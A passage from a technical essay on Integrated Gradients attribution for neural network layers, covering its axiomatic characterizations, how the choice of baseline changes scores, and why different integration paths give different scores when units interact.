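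Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The proof turns the network into a cost-sharing problem. A smooth output has a bounded slope over a bounded region, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and linearity then allows the linear part to be subtracted. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the original four axioms alone guarantee that a method is some kind of average over paths.

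The extra axiom applies only to states in the box between the two endpoints, where every unit lies between its baseline and actual values. In the half-circle example, the box is the straight segment, and the output rises all the way along it. With the coefficient $8/\pi$, the score of −2 for $h_1$ therefore breaks the axiom. Near the top of the circle, however, lowering $h_1$ does lower the output. Whether −2 is a mistake depends on whether those states outside the box are relevant, and the axiom assumes they are not.

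### Symmetry and units of measurement

That repair still leaves many monotone paths, and Sundararajan and colleagues relied on symmetry to choose among them. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate symmetry with the function $h_1h_2$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The first unit's score is the area under the path, and the second unit's score is the area above it. The two areas are equal when the path is the diagonal. The parabola from the previous section has 1/3 of the unit square below it and 2/3 above it, so the conductances of the first and second units are 1/3 and 2/3.

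Those conductances break symmetry, because they are unequal even though $G$ is symmetric in the two units and both go from 0 to 1. The unequal split has some justification, since the output in terms of the input is $x \cdot x^2$, and the second unit supplies two of the three factors of $x$. Symmetry applied to $G$ ignores how the units' values depend on the input.

Lerma and Lucas also showed that the straight line is not the only path that satisfies symmetry. Symmetry constrains how the path treats two units only if they start equal and end equal; otherwise, the path is free to bend. When they do start and end equal, a strictly monotone path must keep them equal throughout. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the converse, that units which stay equal along the path get equal scores, to argue that its own bent path preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas still recommend the straight line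 as the simplest suitable path.

An appendix to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives an example of such a path:

$$\gamma_i(t) = h'_i + (h_i - h'_i)\,t^{(h_i - h'_i)^2}$$

Two units with the same total change in activation also change equally at each point along the path, so the method preserves symmetry. But units with different total changes can receive different scores even when $G$ is symmetric in them. For $G = h_1h_2$ and a layer that moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$, the path is $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$ and the scores are 2/5 and 1/10, whereas IG gives each unit 1/4.

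If we now record the second unit on a doubled scale, so that it goes from 0 to 1, and have $G$ halve it again, the network computes exactly what it did before. But both units now travel the same distance, so the path becomes straight and the scores change to 1/4 and 1/4. Affine scale invariance rules out this change. It requires a method to use the same shape of path for all endpoints, stretched to fit. When every unit goes from 0 to 1, symmetry requires all units to move together, so that shape must be a straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* concludes that a monotone path method with both properties must be IG.

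Any bent path must lose at least one of monotonicity, symmetry and affine scale invariance. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) claims that changing only the path "preserves IG's full axiomatic guarantees", which can be true only if the list of guarantees omits at least one of these three. Conductance keeps affine scale invariance, because rescaling a hidden unit also rescales its path, but it can lack monotonicity and symmetry.

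*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* contains three more theorems that arrive at IG, and these do not assume a path at all:

- Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance give IG if one adds proportionality. This axiom covers outputs that depend only on the sum of the activations, with a baseline of zero, and makes the scores proportional to the activations. For $(h_1 + h_2)^2$ at $(1, 3)$, they are 4 and 12. Moving $h_1$ first and $h_2$ afterwards would give 1 and 15. The paper admits that the axiom makes more obvious sense for dividing the return on an investment.
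- Completeness, dummy and linearity give IG if one adds symmetric monotonicity. If the output is nowhere more sensitive to one unit than to another, the first unit's score per unit of movement must be no larger than the second's. The axiom also gives 0 to any unit that ends where it started, which forbids the half-circle result outright.
- A rule for products and a continuity condition also suffice. The rule divides credit by exponents, so $h_1^{100}h_2$ with a zero baseline gives 100/101 of the output to $h_1$. The Shapley value would give each unit half. The continuity condition carries the rule over from polynomials to other smooth functions.

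The paper still expresses doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. After surveying the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This seems right for curved paths. Each of the theorems includes at least one assumption that a curved path may violate for good reason, so none of them can show that using a curved path is a mistake.

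### Rotating the axes

The axioms so far take the individual units as given. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends IG for hidden layers, starts from the idea that a layer's activations form a vector with no obviously special set of axes. A researcher may therefore rotate the axes until one points from the baseline to the actual activation. Every other coordinate then has the same value at both ends. The post requires that the coordinate along that axis receive all of the output change and the others none, on the grounds that inactive coordinates cannot have influenced anything.

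IG meets this requirement because its path never leaves the axis. To show that other monotone paths fail, the post sketches a proof with an output that grows along the axis and fades away from it. For two units, with $u_1$ measured along the axis and $u_2$ perpendicular to it, the output is essentially

$$G = u_1 e^{-z u_2^2}$$

for some positive number $z$. A bent path has to leave the axis and come back. Integration by parts gives the perpendicular coordinate the score

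$$A_{u_2} = \int \left(1 - e^{-z u_2^2}\right) du_1$$

This is positive whenever the path bends while $u_1$ keeps rising, as $u_1$ does on any path that is monotone in the original units. For example, if the layer goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ by moving first one unit and then the other, with $z = 10$, the perpendicular coordinate receives about 60% of the output change. Averaging over several paths does not help, because there are no negative scores to cancel the positive ones.

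The post's proof sketch needs two corrections. First, a single perpendicular coordinate can score below 0 in a layer of three or more units, contrary to the post's claim. The argument still works because the sum of the perpendicular scores is positive on every bent monotone path, which is enough for the proof. Second, the post applies Friedman's theorem to networks but omits the extra axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues found necessary, so its result covers averages of monotone paths, not every method that satisfies its first four axioms.

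The requirement must also refer to the same curve described in both sets of axes. If a method drew a new monotone path after the rotation, each perpendicular coordinate would start and end at the same value, so it would have to stay constant, and every monotone path method would meet the requirement.

Rotating the axes changes IG's scores but not its path. For $h_1h_2$ with a baseline of zero and an actual activation of $(1,1)$, the scores are 1/2 and 1/2 in the original axes and 1 and 0 in the rotated ones. A comment under the post acknowledges an awkward consequence: for a single input, the relevant direction is always, trivially, the direction of the activation vector. Apollo Research therefore compares many inputs. The premise that no axes are special is also more convincing for some layers than for others, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately and so makes the units special axes.

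The argument also assumes a flat space with an origin, which is a larger problem for curved representations. Under this assumption, a coordinate perpendicular to a straight line from the baseline is inactive if it is 0 at both ends. On a ring of weekdays, Tuesday and Wednesday lie off the straight line from Monday to Thursday, so the perpendicular coordinates are 0 at the ends but active in between.

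The half circle shows how much the result depends on the coordinates. Instead of using $h_1$ and $h_2$, we can describe each point by its angle and its distance from the centre. Only the angle differs between $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Along the arc, only the angle changes, so it gets the whole output change of 2, which satisfies sensitivity(a). Along IG's straight line, the distance falls from 1 to 0 at the centre, then rises back to 1. The angle jumps at the centre, but the output doesn't depend on the angle there, so the angle gets no attribution. The distance gets the whole 2 despite being the same at both endpoints, so IG violates sensitivity(a) in these coordinates.

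The axioms favour the straight line only if we have already decided that the units, or rotated versions of them, are the right coordinates. That decision assumes part of the answer when the question is whether the model uses the angle.

### Is completeness worth having?

Everything above assumes that attributions should satisfy completeness, but one commenter on the Apollo Research post does not see why they need to. The commenter also doubts that the derivative at the baseline matters and thinks no sensible method can satisfy completeness. The tentative reply was that completeness normalizes the scores, and that unbounded numbers can hardly be called attributions.

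The product example from the previous section supports the objection. In that example, the effects of setting each unit to 0 separately sum to twice the change in output, so no complete set of scores can match both effects. Completeness therefore doesn't help here if the scores are meant to predict what happens when a single unit changes.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to completeness for a different reason. They prove that any method with completeness, dummy (which they call sensitivity) and linearity gives each unit an attribution equal to its movement times a single gradient, plus a remainder. If the method is also continuous in a certain sense, the curvature of the output limits the remainder. They conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keep only linearity.

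This is less damaging to IG than it sounds. The remainder can be the whole score, as in the capped network, where the gradient at the actual activation is 0. The limit on the remainder also does not apply to IG, because it requires continuity, meaning that a small change to the output function changes the scores only a little. Adding $\varepsilon\sin(k(h_1 - h_2))$ to an output changes it by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, but on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the first unit's score changes by $\varepsilon k$, which can be arbitrarily large.

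The reply to the commenter is also weak, because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. The path with ten laps satisfied it with scores of 10.5 and −9.5. Keeping each score between 0 and the total requires a monotone path and an output that never falls along it. Completeness does give the scores a common unit, so that a score of 0.3 means 0.3 of a logit, and it provides a check on the numerical integration.

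Those benefits are not indispensable. Apollo Research gives up completeness when it combines scores from many inputs, because it takes the root mean square of each score across inputs to keep positive and negative values from canceling. The combined scores no longer add up to the change in output, but Apollo reports that they seem to work in practice.

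## How much does the choice of baseline activation change the answer?

A path-integrated score explains the difference between two outputs, so it depends on the baseline, which the axioms in the previous section take as given. For example, the units that explain why the model answered Rome and not Paris may differ from those that explain why it answered Rome more confidently than it does on average. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) makes a similar point about image classifiers, where each baseline implies an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

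Take the output $G = h_1h_2$ again, with the actual activation at $(1,1)$ and a straight path from a baseline $(a,b)$. The first unit moves by $1-a$, and its average gradient is the average of $h_2$ along the path, which is $(1+b)/2$. The scores are therefore

$$A_1 = \frac{(1-a)(1+b)}{2}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{(1-b)(1+a)}{2}$$

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $h_1$ | Score of $h_2$ | Sum |
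|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Every row uses the same network, input and path shape. The first four rows also have the same output at the baseline, so their scores always sum to 1, yet the score of $h_1$ goes from 0.5 to a negative value.

With the baseline $(1,0)$, $h_1$ scores 0 even though the output would drop to 0 without it. This happens because every score on a straight path contains the factor $h_i - h'_i$, so a unit at its baseline value always scores 0. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where the black pixels of a blackbird can't receive any credit if the baseline is a black image.

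### Starting from zero

Zero is the easiest baseline to choose, and in some layers it has a reasonable meaning. Lundstrom and colleagues switch off hidden units in an image classifier by setting them to zero, reasoning that a ReLU unit at zero indicates that its feature is absent. For such a unit, IG from zero measures what the feature's presence contributed.

A zero baseline cannot measure what a unit contributed by being inactive. Suppose a unit usually has the value 1 and suppresses an answer, so that $G = 1 - h_1$, but on one input the unit is 0 and the model gives the answer. With a zero baseline, the unit doesn't move, so its score is 0. With the unit's usual value as the baseline, it moves by −1 where the gradient is −1, so its score is +1. Someone who wants to know why the model gave this answer here, when it usually doesn't, needs the second score.

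Constants are another difficulty. Layers add fixed numbers, called biases, to their activations, and it is often convenient to treat a bias as one more unit whose value never changes. Apollo Research asks whether the baseline for that unit should be zero as well. The answer affects the other scores. Let $G = \max(h_1 - c, 0)$, where $h_1$ goes from 0 to 2 and the constant $c$ is 1:

- If $c$ also starts from zero, the path is $(2t, t)$. The output rises all the way along it, and the scores are 2 for $h_1$ and −1 for $c$.
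- If $c$ stays at 1, the output is flat for the first half of the path, and the scores are 1 and 0.

Both pairs sum to 1. But the constant was not 0 on any input, so the score of 2 for $h_1$ partly reflects a different network with a smaller bias.

In language models there is a further problem with zero, because many of them rescale a vector of activations to a standard length before the next component reads it. Multiplying all the activations by 0.1 then makes no difference to what that component receives. A two-unit version is

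$$G = \frac{h_1}{\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}}$$

On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output is 0.71 everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The gradients, however, are $\pm 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,t)$, which grow without limit towards the start of the path. Starting the integral at $t = 0.01$ gives scores of 1.63 and −1.63, while starting it at $t = 0.0001$ gives 3.26 and −3.26. In practice, model designers add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. This keeps the scores finite, but their size then depends on the constant.

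In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) found large gradients near zero in a real model. They took a sentence for which Llama 3.2 predicts "liberal" and moved its embeddings from zero to their actual values. At the actual values, the gradient was largest at "Columbia", which seems the right word to pick out. About 1% of the way along the path, the gradients were much larger and fell almost entirely on the first few words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, a tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. At intermediate points, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. IG averages the gradients along the whole path, so the early words dominated its scores and "Columbia" was hard to see. The rescaling just described probably explains part of why the gradients near zero were so large,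 though Liu and colleagues don't discuss it.

They also ran a larger test on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with two datasets. For each scoring method, they removed the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The most useful comparison is between IG and input times gradient. With a zero baseline, they differ only in that IG uses the average gradient over the path, while input times gradient uses the gradient at the actual input. IG did clearly worse in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, about equally well in five, and better in one.

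Liu and colleagues conclude that IG performs poorly for language models, but their robustness check suggests that this holds only for some models. In the main test, they removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros. When they used padding tokens instead, IG was clearly worse than the other method only for the two Llama models, and the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in the other eight combinations. So the zero baseline clearly hurt IG in Llama and apparently didn't in Qwen, while the result for Gemma depends on how tokens are removed. These tests all concern input embeddings, so they don't measure how bad a zero baseline is in the middle of a network.

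### The average activation

The usual alternative to a zero baseline is the dataset mean. The scores then reflect how the current input differs from a typical one. A unit whose activation never changes gets a score of zero, because it is always at its mean.

If the baseline is each unit's usual activation, a unit that is active at about the same level on every input will always score close to 0, even if the model needs it. This may be what the researcher wants when looking for features specific to one sentence, but it is misleading in a list of everything the model needs.

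The mean may also be far from any typical activation. If the activations for the days of the week are evenly spaced around a ring, their mean is the centre of the ring, which is not the activation for any day. Every score then measures a change from the value of $G$ at that centre.

Apollo Research points out a less obvious problem that appears when comparing layers. A layer's mean activation generally differs from the activation produced by feeding in the previous layer's mean. Suppose a network has an input $x$, one hidden unit $h = \max(x, 0)$, and an output equal to $h$. The dataset contains two inputs, −1 and 1, and we want to explain the output for $x = 1$.

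- Measured at the input, the baseline is the mean of −1 and 1, which is 0. The network's output for 0 is 0, so the input receives a score of 1.
- Measured at the hidden unit, the baseline is the mean of 0 and 1, which is 1/2. The output there is 1/2, so the hidden unit receives a score of 1/2.

Everything that reaches the output passes through both, yet one gets twice the credit of the other. Both calculations are correct, but one explains a change in output from 0 to 1 and the other a change from 1/2 to 1. In a deep network each layer will have its own total, so a higher score is little reason to say that a unit in layer 5 matters more than one in layer 10.

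A zero baseline doesn't reliably avoid this. Apollo Research gives the example of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that equals 1/2 at zero. If every unit in one layer is at zero, a sigmoid unit with no bias in the next layer is at 1/2. Any layer with biases behaves similarly. In the post, Apollo Research says it doesn't yet have a good, principled framework for choosing a baseline.

The totals match if all the baselines come from one run on a single reference input, because the attributions at every complete layer then sum to the same change in output. Conductance uses such baselines automatically, since its path starts from an input. The mismatch arises because the mean of a dataset is not a single input.

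### The activations from another prompt

For a language model, the reference input is often a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. If the Louvre sentence from the patching example is the baseline for the Colosseum sentence, the scores show which units account for the change of city. The model actually produces these baseline activations, and the scores add up to the same total at every layer.

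Here the method is meant to give scores near zero to units that encode what the two prompts share, such as $h_1$ in the row for $(1,0)$ in the table.

But those scores are only about this contrast. It would be wrong to read the 0 for $h_1$ as evidence that the model doesn't use $h_1$. If the second prompt were an Italian sentence about the Louvre, the units that encode the language would start to move and could take a large share of the credit, although nothing about the English run had changed. A contrasting prompt has to differ in exactly the respect that the researcher cares about, and it is not always easy to find one that does. For many behaviours there is no obvious sentence that counts as the opposite. (Which baseline suits a particular intervention is a separate matter, and depends on what the intervention puts in place of the activation.)

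### Absence as the model learned it

Other proposals try to get the baseline from the model, so that the researcher doesn't have to decide what "absent" looks like.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use the embedding of a mask token as the baseline for IG on the input tokens. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns during training to restore words that have been replaced with the mask token. The token's embedding therefore comes to represent a position about which the model has no information. Madsen and colleagues argue that an ordinary language model has no equivalent, because it only learns to predict the next word and never learns to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information.

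This is a good answer to what the baseline means, since the scores compare knowing the word with not knowing it. But Madsen and colleagues also say that the model was trained on every state along the path, which the training procedure doesn't support. In training, each position holds either a word or the mask token. It never holds an embedding that is 30% of the way from one to the other, and the integral uses mostly such blends.

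Their IG scores apply to input tokens only. One could extend the idea to hidden layers by using the activations from a fully masked prompt as the baseline, and the attributions would then sum to the same total at every layer. Those activations would not be blank, because a model trained to predict masked words encodes some expectation about them. They would represent the model's state before it has processed any actual words, which may be as close to "absent" as a hidden layer can get.

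Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, construct a separate baseline for every input and need no special training. Their complaint is that a fixed baseline introduces a bias that the model doesn't have. They show that a black baseline misses dark parts of an object, such as the hull of a boat, that a blurred baseline fails on blurred photographs, and that a noisy one gives erratic scores to neighbouring pixels. Their replacement takes three steps:

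1. Change the model's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on this image. They call this unlearning.
2. Go back to the original model, and search for a small change to the image that makes its output match that of the altered model.
3. Use the changed image as the baseline, and apply IG as usual.

In tests on six image classifiers, this baseline lowered the model's confidence by 70% to 95%. The confidence also rose much more steadily along the path than with a black image, which is not very surprising because the path is short and starts at a point chosen for its low confidence. Choi and colleagues also measured how well the scores of groups of pixels predicted the effect of removing those pixels. The correlations improved in every model but were still low, at 0.06 to 0.18, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for IG with a black image.

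The meaning of this baseline is also less clear than that of the mask token. By the paper's own measure of visual similarity, the changed image is almost identical to the original, and it is odd to call a baseline featureless if a person can't see that anything is missing. It looks more like an adversarial example, an input with a tiny alteration that makes a model fail. The scores then identify which pixels separate this image from a nearby one for which the model's prediction is uncertain. That is a legitimate question, but a much more local one than which parts of the picture mattered.

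Unusually, Choi and colleagues include a test on hidden activations, which they call preliminary. They used 100 counterfactual prompts and three small language models, and perturbed the embeddings to get a baseline for each prompt. They compared attribution patching, the one-gradient estimate, with actual activation patching in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The distance between estimate and measurement was about half as large with the unlearned baseline as with a random one. It was 3.12 against 6.64 in Pythia-1b, 15.26 against 35.00 in GPT-2 medium, and 5.25 against 10.17 in Llama 3.2 1B.

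These figures are hard to interpret because a gradient estimate is more accurate over a short distance, and the method deliberately keeps its baseline close to the input. The effects of patching may also be smaller when the baseline is nearby, so the same relative error would produce a smaller distance. The comparison needed either the size of the effects or a random baseline at the same distance. It should also have included a baseline from an ordinary contrasting prompt, which most researchers would use. Choi and colleagues also report that when they converted the unlearned embeddings back into the nearest words, they got the original prompt, so the baseline and the input corresponded to the same words.

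Some recent work on images uses no baseline input. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) instead explores the model's confidence at random to find the features whose removal makes that confidence collapse.

### Many baselines instead of one

If no single baseline is right, one can draw many of them from a distribution and average the scores. Lundstrom and colleagues define this version of IG as

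$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\bigl[\text{IG}_i(x, X')\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of baselines. It might be a set of training examples, which at least are inputs of a kind that the model has seen.

Averaging the scores from several baselines is different from using the average of the baselines as a single baseline. In the example with $G = h_1h_2$, suppose that half of the baselines are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. The scores are 1/2 and 1/2 from the first and 0 and 0 from the second, so the averages are 1/4 and 1/4. If instead half are $(0,1)$ and half are $(1,0)$, the first gives all the credit to $h_1$ and the second gives it all to $h_2$, so the averages are 1/2 and 1/2. Both sets have the same mean, $(0.5, 0.5)$, which as a single baseline gives 3/8 and 3/8. The mean baseline contains no information about which activations occur together, which matters a great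 deal when the output multiplies activations.

Lundstrom and colleagues also worked out what happens to the axioms. Implementation invariance, linearity, the dummy axiom and affine scale invariance carry over without any change. The other four need new wording, and averaged IG satisfies all of them in their new form:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(X')]$, the output minus the average output over the baselines.
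- **Sensitivity(a):** if the baselines differ from the input in one unit only, and their average output differs from the actual output, that unit's score is not 0.
- **Symmetry:** two units that the function treats alike get equal scores if they have equal actual values and if swapping their baseline values leaves the distribution unchanged.
- **Non-decreasing positivity:** no score is negative if the output never falls on the way from any of the baselines to the input.

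The new form of completeness removes the mismatch between layers, as long as we run each baseline input through the network separately and average the scores at the end. In the network with inputs −1 and 1, the input's scores are 1 and 0, which average to 1/2. The hidden unit's baselines are 0 and 1, so its scores are also 1 and 0 and average to 1/2.

Averaging also helps with units that equal their baseline value, because a unit is unlikely to have the same value in every baseline. But scores from different baselines can cancel. With the baselines $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$, the first unit scores +1 and −1, which average to 0, although it accounted for the whole change both times. Someone who looks only at the average would discard the only unit that matters. Averaging also takes more computation, since an exact calculation requires a full path for every baseline.

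The larger issue is which distribution to use. For Shapley values, which need a similar set of reference points, Hentschel (2026) argues in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that the choice should depend on the question being asked. He observes that people commonly use the whole training set, a random part of it or a few cluster centres, because these are representative or convenient. A common question is why the model gave this output and not its unconditional prediction, the one it would make without any information about the case. For that question, he proposes a neutral-prediction reference, made up of real data for which the model's prediction is close to the unconditional one.

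Fixing the baseline's output in this way settles the total attribution but not how to divide it between the units. Suppose the neutral output is 1/4. When $G = h_1h_2$, the points $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.25, 1)$ and $(1, 0.25)$ all have that output, so each leaves a change of 3/4 to explain. From $(0.5, 0.5)$ each unit receives 3/8, from $(0.25, 1)$ the first unit receives all of it, and from $(1, 0.25)$ the second unit does. The average attribution then depends on how often each point occurs in real data. Weighting baselines by their frequency seems better than choosing one for convenience, and it makes the dependence on the data explicit. The same model can therefore give different scores for the same input if the reference data come from another population.

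Hentschel's proposal concerns a model's inputs. To apply it to a hidden layer, a researcher could record the layer's activations for each of the neutral inputs and average IG over those baselines. Each baseline would then be an activation the model produces, though the points along the straight path from it might not be.

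## Why do two paths between the same activations give different scores?

The baseline determines the total to be divided among the units, but not the path. When $G = h_1h_2$ and the activations move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the straight line gives each unit 1/2, while the curve $(t, t^2)$ gives 1/3 and 2/3. A theorem from vector calculus gives the exact size of this difference and the property of the network that causes it.

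### The area between two paths

Take a layer of two units and two paths with the same endpoints, one above the other, with $h_1$ rising steadily along both. Write $u(h_1)$ and $l(h_1)$ for the value of $h_2$ on the upper and lower path. The score of unit 1 is the integral of $\partial G/\partial h_1$ as $h_1$ rises from its baseline value $a$ to its actual value $b$, so the two scores differ by

$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \int_a^b \left[\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_1}\bigl(h_1, u(h_1)\bigr) - \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_1}\bigl(h_1, l(h_1)\bigr)\right] dh_1$$

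The bracket compares the output's sensitivity to $h_1$ at two points that differ only in $h_2$. That sensitivity changes with $h_2$ at a rate equal to the mixed second derivative of $G$. Adding up the changes between the lower and the upper path gives

$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint_D \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial h_1\,\partial h_2}\; dh_2\, dh_1$$

where $D$ is the region between the paths. The score of unit 2 differs by the same amount with the opposite sign, because the total is the same on both paths. Green's theorem extends the result to paths that double back or cross, as long as areas traversed in opposite directions count with opposite signs.

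For $G = h_1h_2$ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference in scores is simply the enclosed area. Between the straight line and the curve $(t, t^2)$ that area is

$$\int_0^1 (t - t^2)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

which is exactly how much less $h_1$ receives on the curve. An L-shaped path that moves $h_1$ first and $h_2$ afterwards encloses an area of 1/2 with the straight line, so $h_1$ should score 0 and $h_2$ should score 1. A direct calculation agrees. While $h_1$ moves, $h_2$ is still 0 and the output doesn't respond.

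The same formula explains the strange scores in the section on axioms. In the example from Lundstrom and colleagues, each lap around the unit square encloses an area of 1, so each lap moves 1 from one unit's score to the other's. The half circle encloses an area of $\pi/2$, where the mixed derivative is $4/\pi$. Their product is 2, the amount that moved from $h_1$ to $h_2$.

### Interaction between units

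The mixed derivative measures interaction, meaning how much the effect of one unit depends on the value of another. Without interaction, the path makes no difference. Suppose the output is a sum of functions of single units:

$$G = f_1(h_1) + f_2(h_2) + \dots + f_n(h_n)$$

If the output is a sum of functions $f_i(h_i)$, each depending on one unit, the score of unit $i$ is $f_i(h_i) - f_i(h'_i)$ on every path, however sharply $f_i$ bends. All path methods therefore give the same scores for such an output, although Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that each path between two points yields a different attribution method. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) proves the converse for smooth functions on a rectangular region. If, for every pair of points, each unit's score is the same on all paths between them, the output must be a sum of single-unit functions. The choice of path therefore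 matters because units interact, and nonlinearity alone is not enough to make it matter.

In the last hidden layer of a simple image classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so each unit's score is its weight times the change in its activation, whichever path is used. A language model usually rescales its final activations before computing logits, so each unit's effect depends on all the others, and different paths can give different scores.

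Interaction can also hide in kinks. Take

$$G = \max(h_1 + h_2 - 1,\; 0)$$

and the same endpoints as before. The mixed derivative is 0 everywhere except on the line $h_1 + h_2 = 1$, where it doesn't exist, so the area formula seems to predict no path dependence. Yet the straight line gives 1/2 and 1/2, and the L-shaped path gives 0 and 1. The formula fails here because it assumes a smooth output, but the earlier comparison of gradients on the two paths still holds. The gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, and the paths lie on different sides of it for part of the way. A program that looked for interaction in a pure ReLU network by computing second derivatives would therefore find almost none, even if the scores depended heavily on the path.

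The difference between two paths' scores also depends on how the units interact. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) uses the three-dimensional relative of Green's theorem to compare IG with the Shapley value, which averages over staircase-shaped paths. It proves that the two methods agree whenever the output is a sum of single-unit functions and products of two units. Each staircase has a partner that moves the units in the reverse order, and the two enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the straight line. Since the mixed derivatives are constant, the staircases' differences from IG cancel in the Shapley average.

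When the interaction between two activations varies across activation space, the score differences between the straight path and the two paths that change one activation at a time no longer cancel. For $G = h_1h_2^2$, with both activations going from 0 to 1, the mixed derivative is $2h_2$, which is larger on average above the straight line than below it. IG, which follows the straight line, gives 1/3 to $h_1$ and 2/3 to $h_2$, while the Shapley value, which averages the other two paths, gives 1/2 to each.

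### How far apart the scores can get

For a smooth output and two paths that enclose a region without looping, the formula implies a bound:

$$\bigl|A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}}\bigr| \;\le\; \text{area}(D) \times \max_D \left|\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial h_1\,\partial h_2}\right|$$

So the choice of path matters little if the two paths stay close together or if the units barely interact in the region between them. The difference in scores equals the bound in the product example, but it can be much smaller than the bound when the interaction changes sign within the region.

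For the weekdays, the area between two paths grows quickly as the days get further apart. Wurgaft and colleagues moved a model's activations between days both along the ring and straight across it. On a regular ring of radius $r$, the arc and the straight line from Monday to Tuesday enclose only $0.06r^2$. From Monday to Thursday they enclose $1.13r^2$, about twenty times as much. The choice of route therefore matters much less when comparing neighbouring days than when comparing days on opposite sides of the ring. Going from Monday to Thursday in three straight steps, through Tuesday and Wednesday, reduces the area between the path and the arc to $0.17r^2$.

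However, those three steps won't give the same unit scores as one long step. The changes in output over successive steps add up to the total change, but a single unit's scores don't add up to its score for the direct step. With $G = h_1h_2$, the straight steps from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and from there to $(1,1)$ both give $h_1$ a score of 0, but the direct line gives it 1/2. This difference equals the area of the triangle between the three points. Cheng, who studies systems that rank items by a computed score, calls it the triangle curl. These differences always sum to zero over all the units.

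Ward and colleagues showed path dependence in a trained model. They generated 600 points with two features, all near a diagonal line, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to sort them into two classes. They then explained 20 predictions on the diagonal, using the 600 points as baselines. The Shapley value and a version of IG adapted to the jumps in decision trees both gave the two features nearly equal credit.

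Ward and colleagues next retrained the model with a few additional points scattered away from the diagonal. With 100 such points, the first feature's Shapley value was more than twice the second's for some predictions, and with 200 points it was up to six times as large. The straight-line scores changed far less, because the added points mainly changed the model away from the diagonal, where the straight lines spend much less of their length than the staircase paths do. Ward and colleagues therefore recommend the straight line when no other path is more meaningful. However, their data lay along a straight band. When the activations for weekdays form a ring, a straight line between two of them leaves the data.

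### Layers with many units

In a layer with many units, two paths enclose a surface instead of a flat region, and a unit's score depends on its interactions with all the others. Cheng gives the general formula for the difference between paths $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_0$:

$$A_i^{\gamma_1} - A_i^{\gamma_0} = \sum_{j \ne i} \int_\Sigma \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial h_j\,\partial h_i}\; dh_j \wedge dh_i$$

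Here $\Sigma$ is any surface whose edge consists of the two paths. The symbol $dh_j \wedge dh_i$ is the area of a small piece of the surface projected onto the plane of units $j$ and $i$, with a sign that depends on which way the piece faces. Each unit $j$ other than $i$ therefore contributes an area times an interaction, as in two dimensions, and the bound becomes a sum of these products. In a layer with thousands of units, many tiny contributions can add up to a large difference.

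The changes in a unit's score from different interactions can also cancel. Let $G = h_1h_2 + h_1h_3$ and compare the straight line from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$ with the path $(t, t^2, \sqrt{t})$. The straight line gives $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. On the bent path, $h_2$ lags behind $h_1$ and $h_3$ runs ahead of it, and the scores are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The score of $h_1$ is the same on both paths, although $h_1$ has the most interactions. A unit that gets the same score on two paths may therefore still interact strongly with other units.

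### Speed along the route

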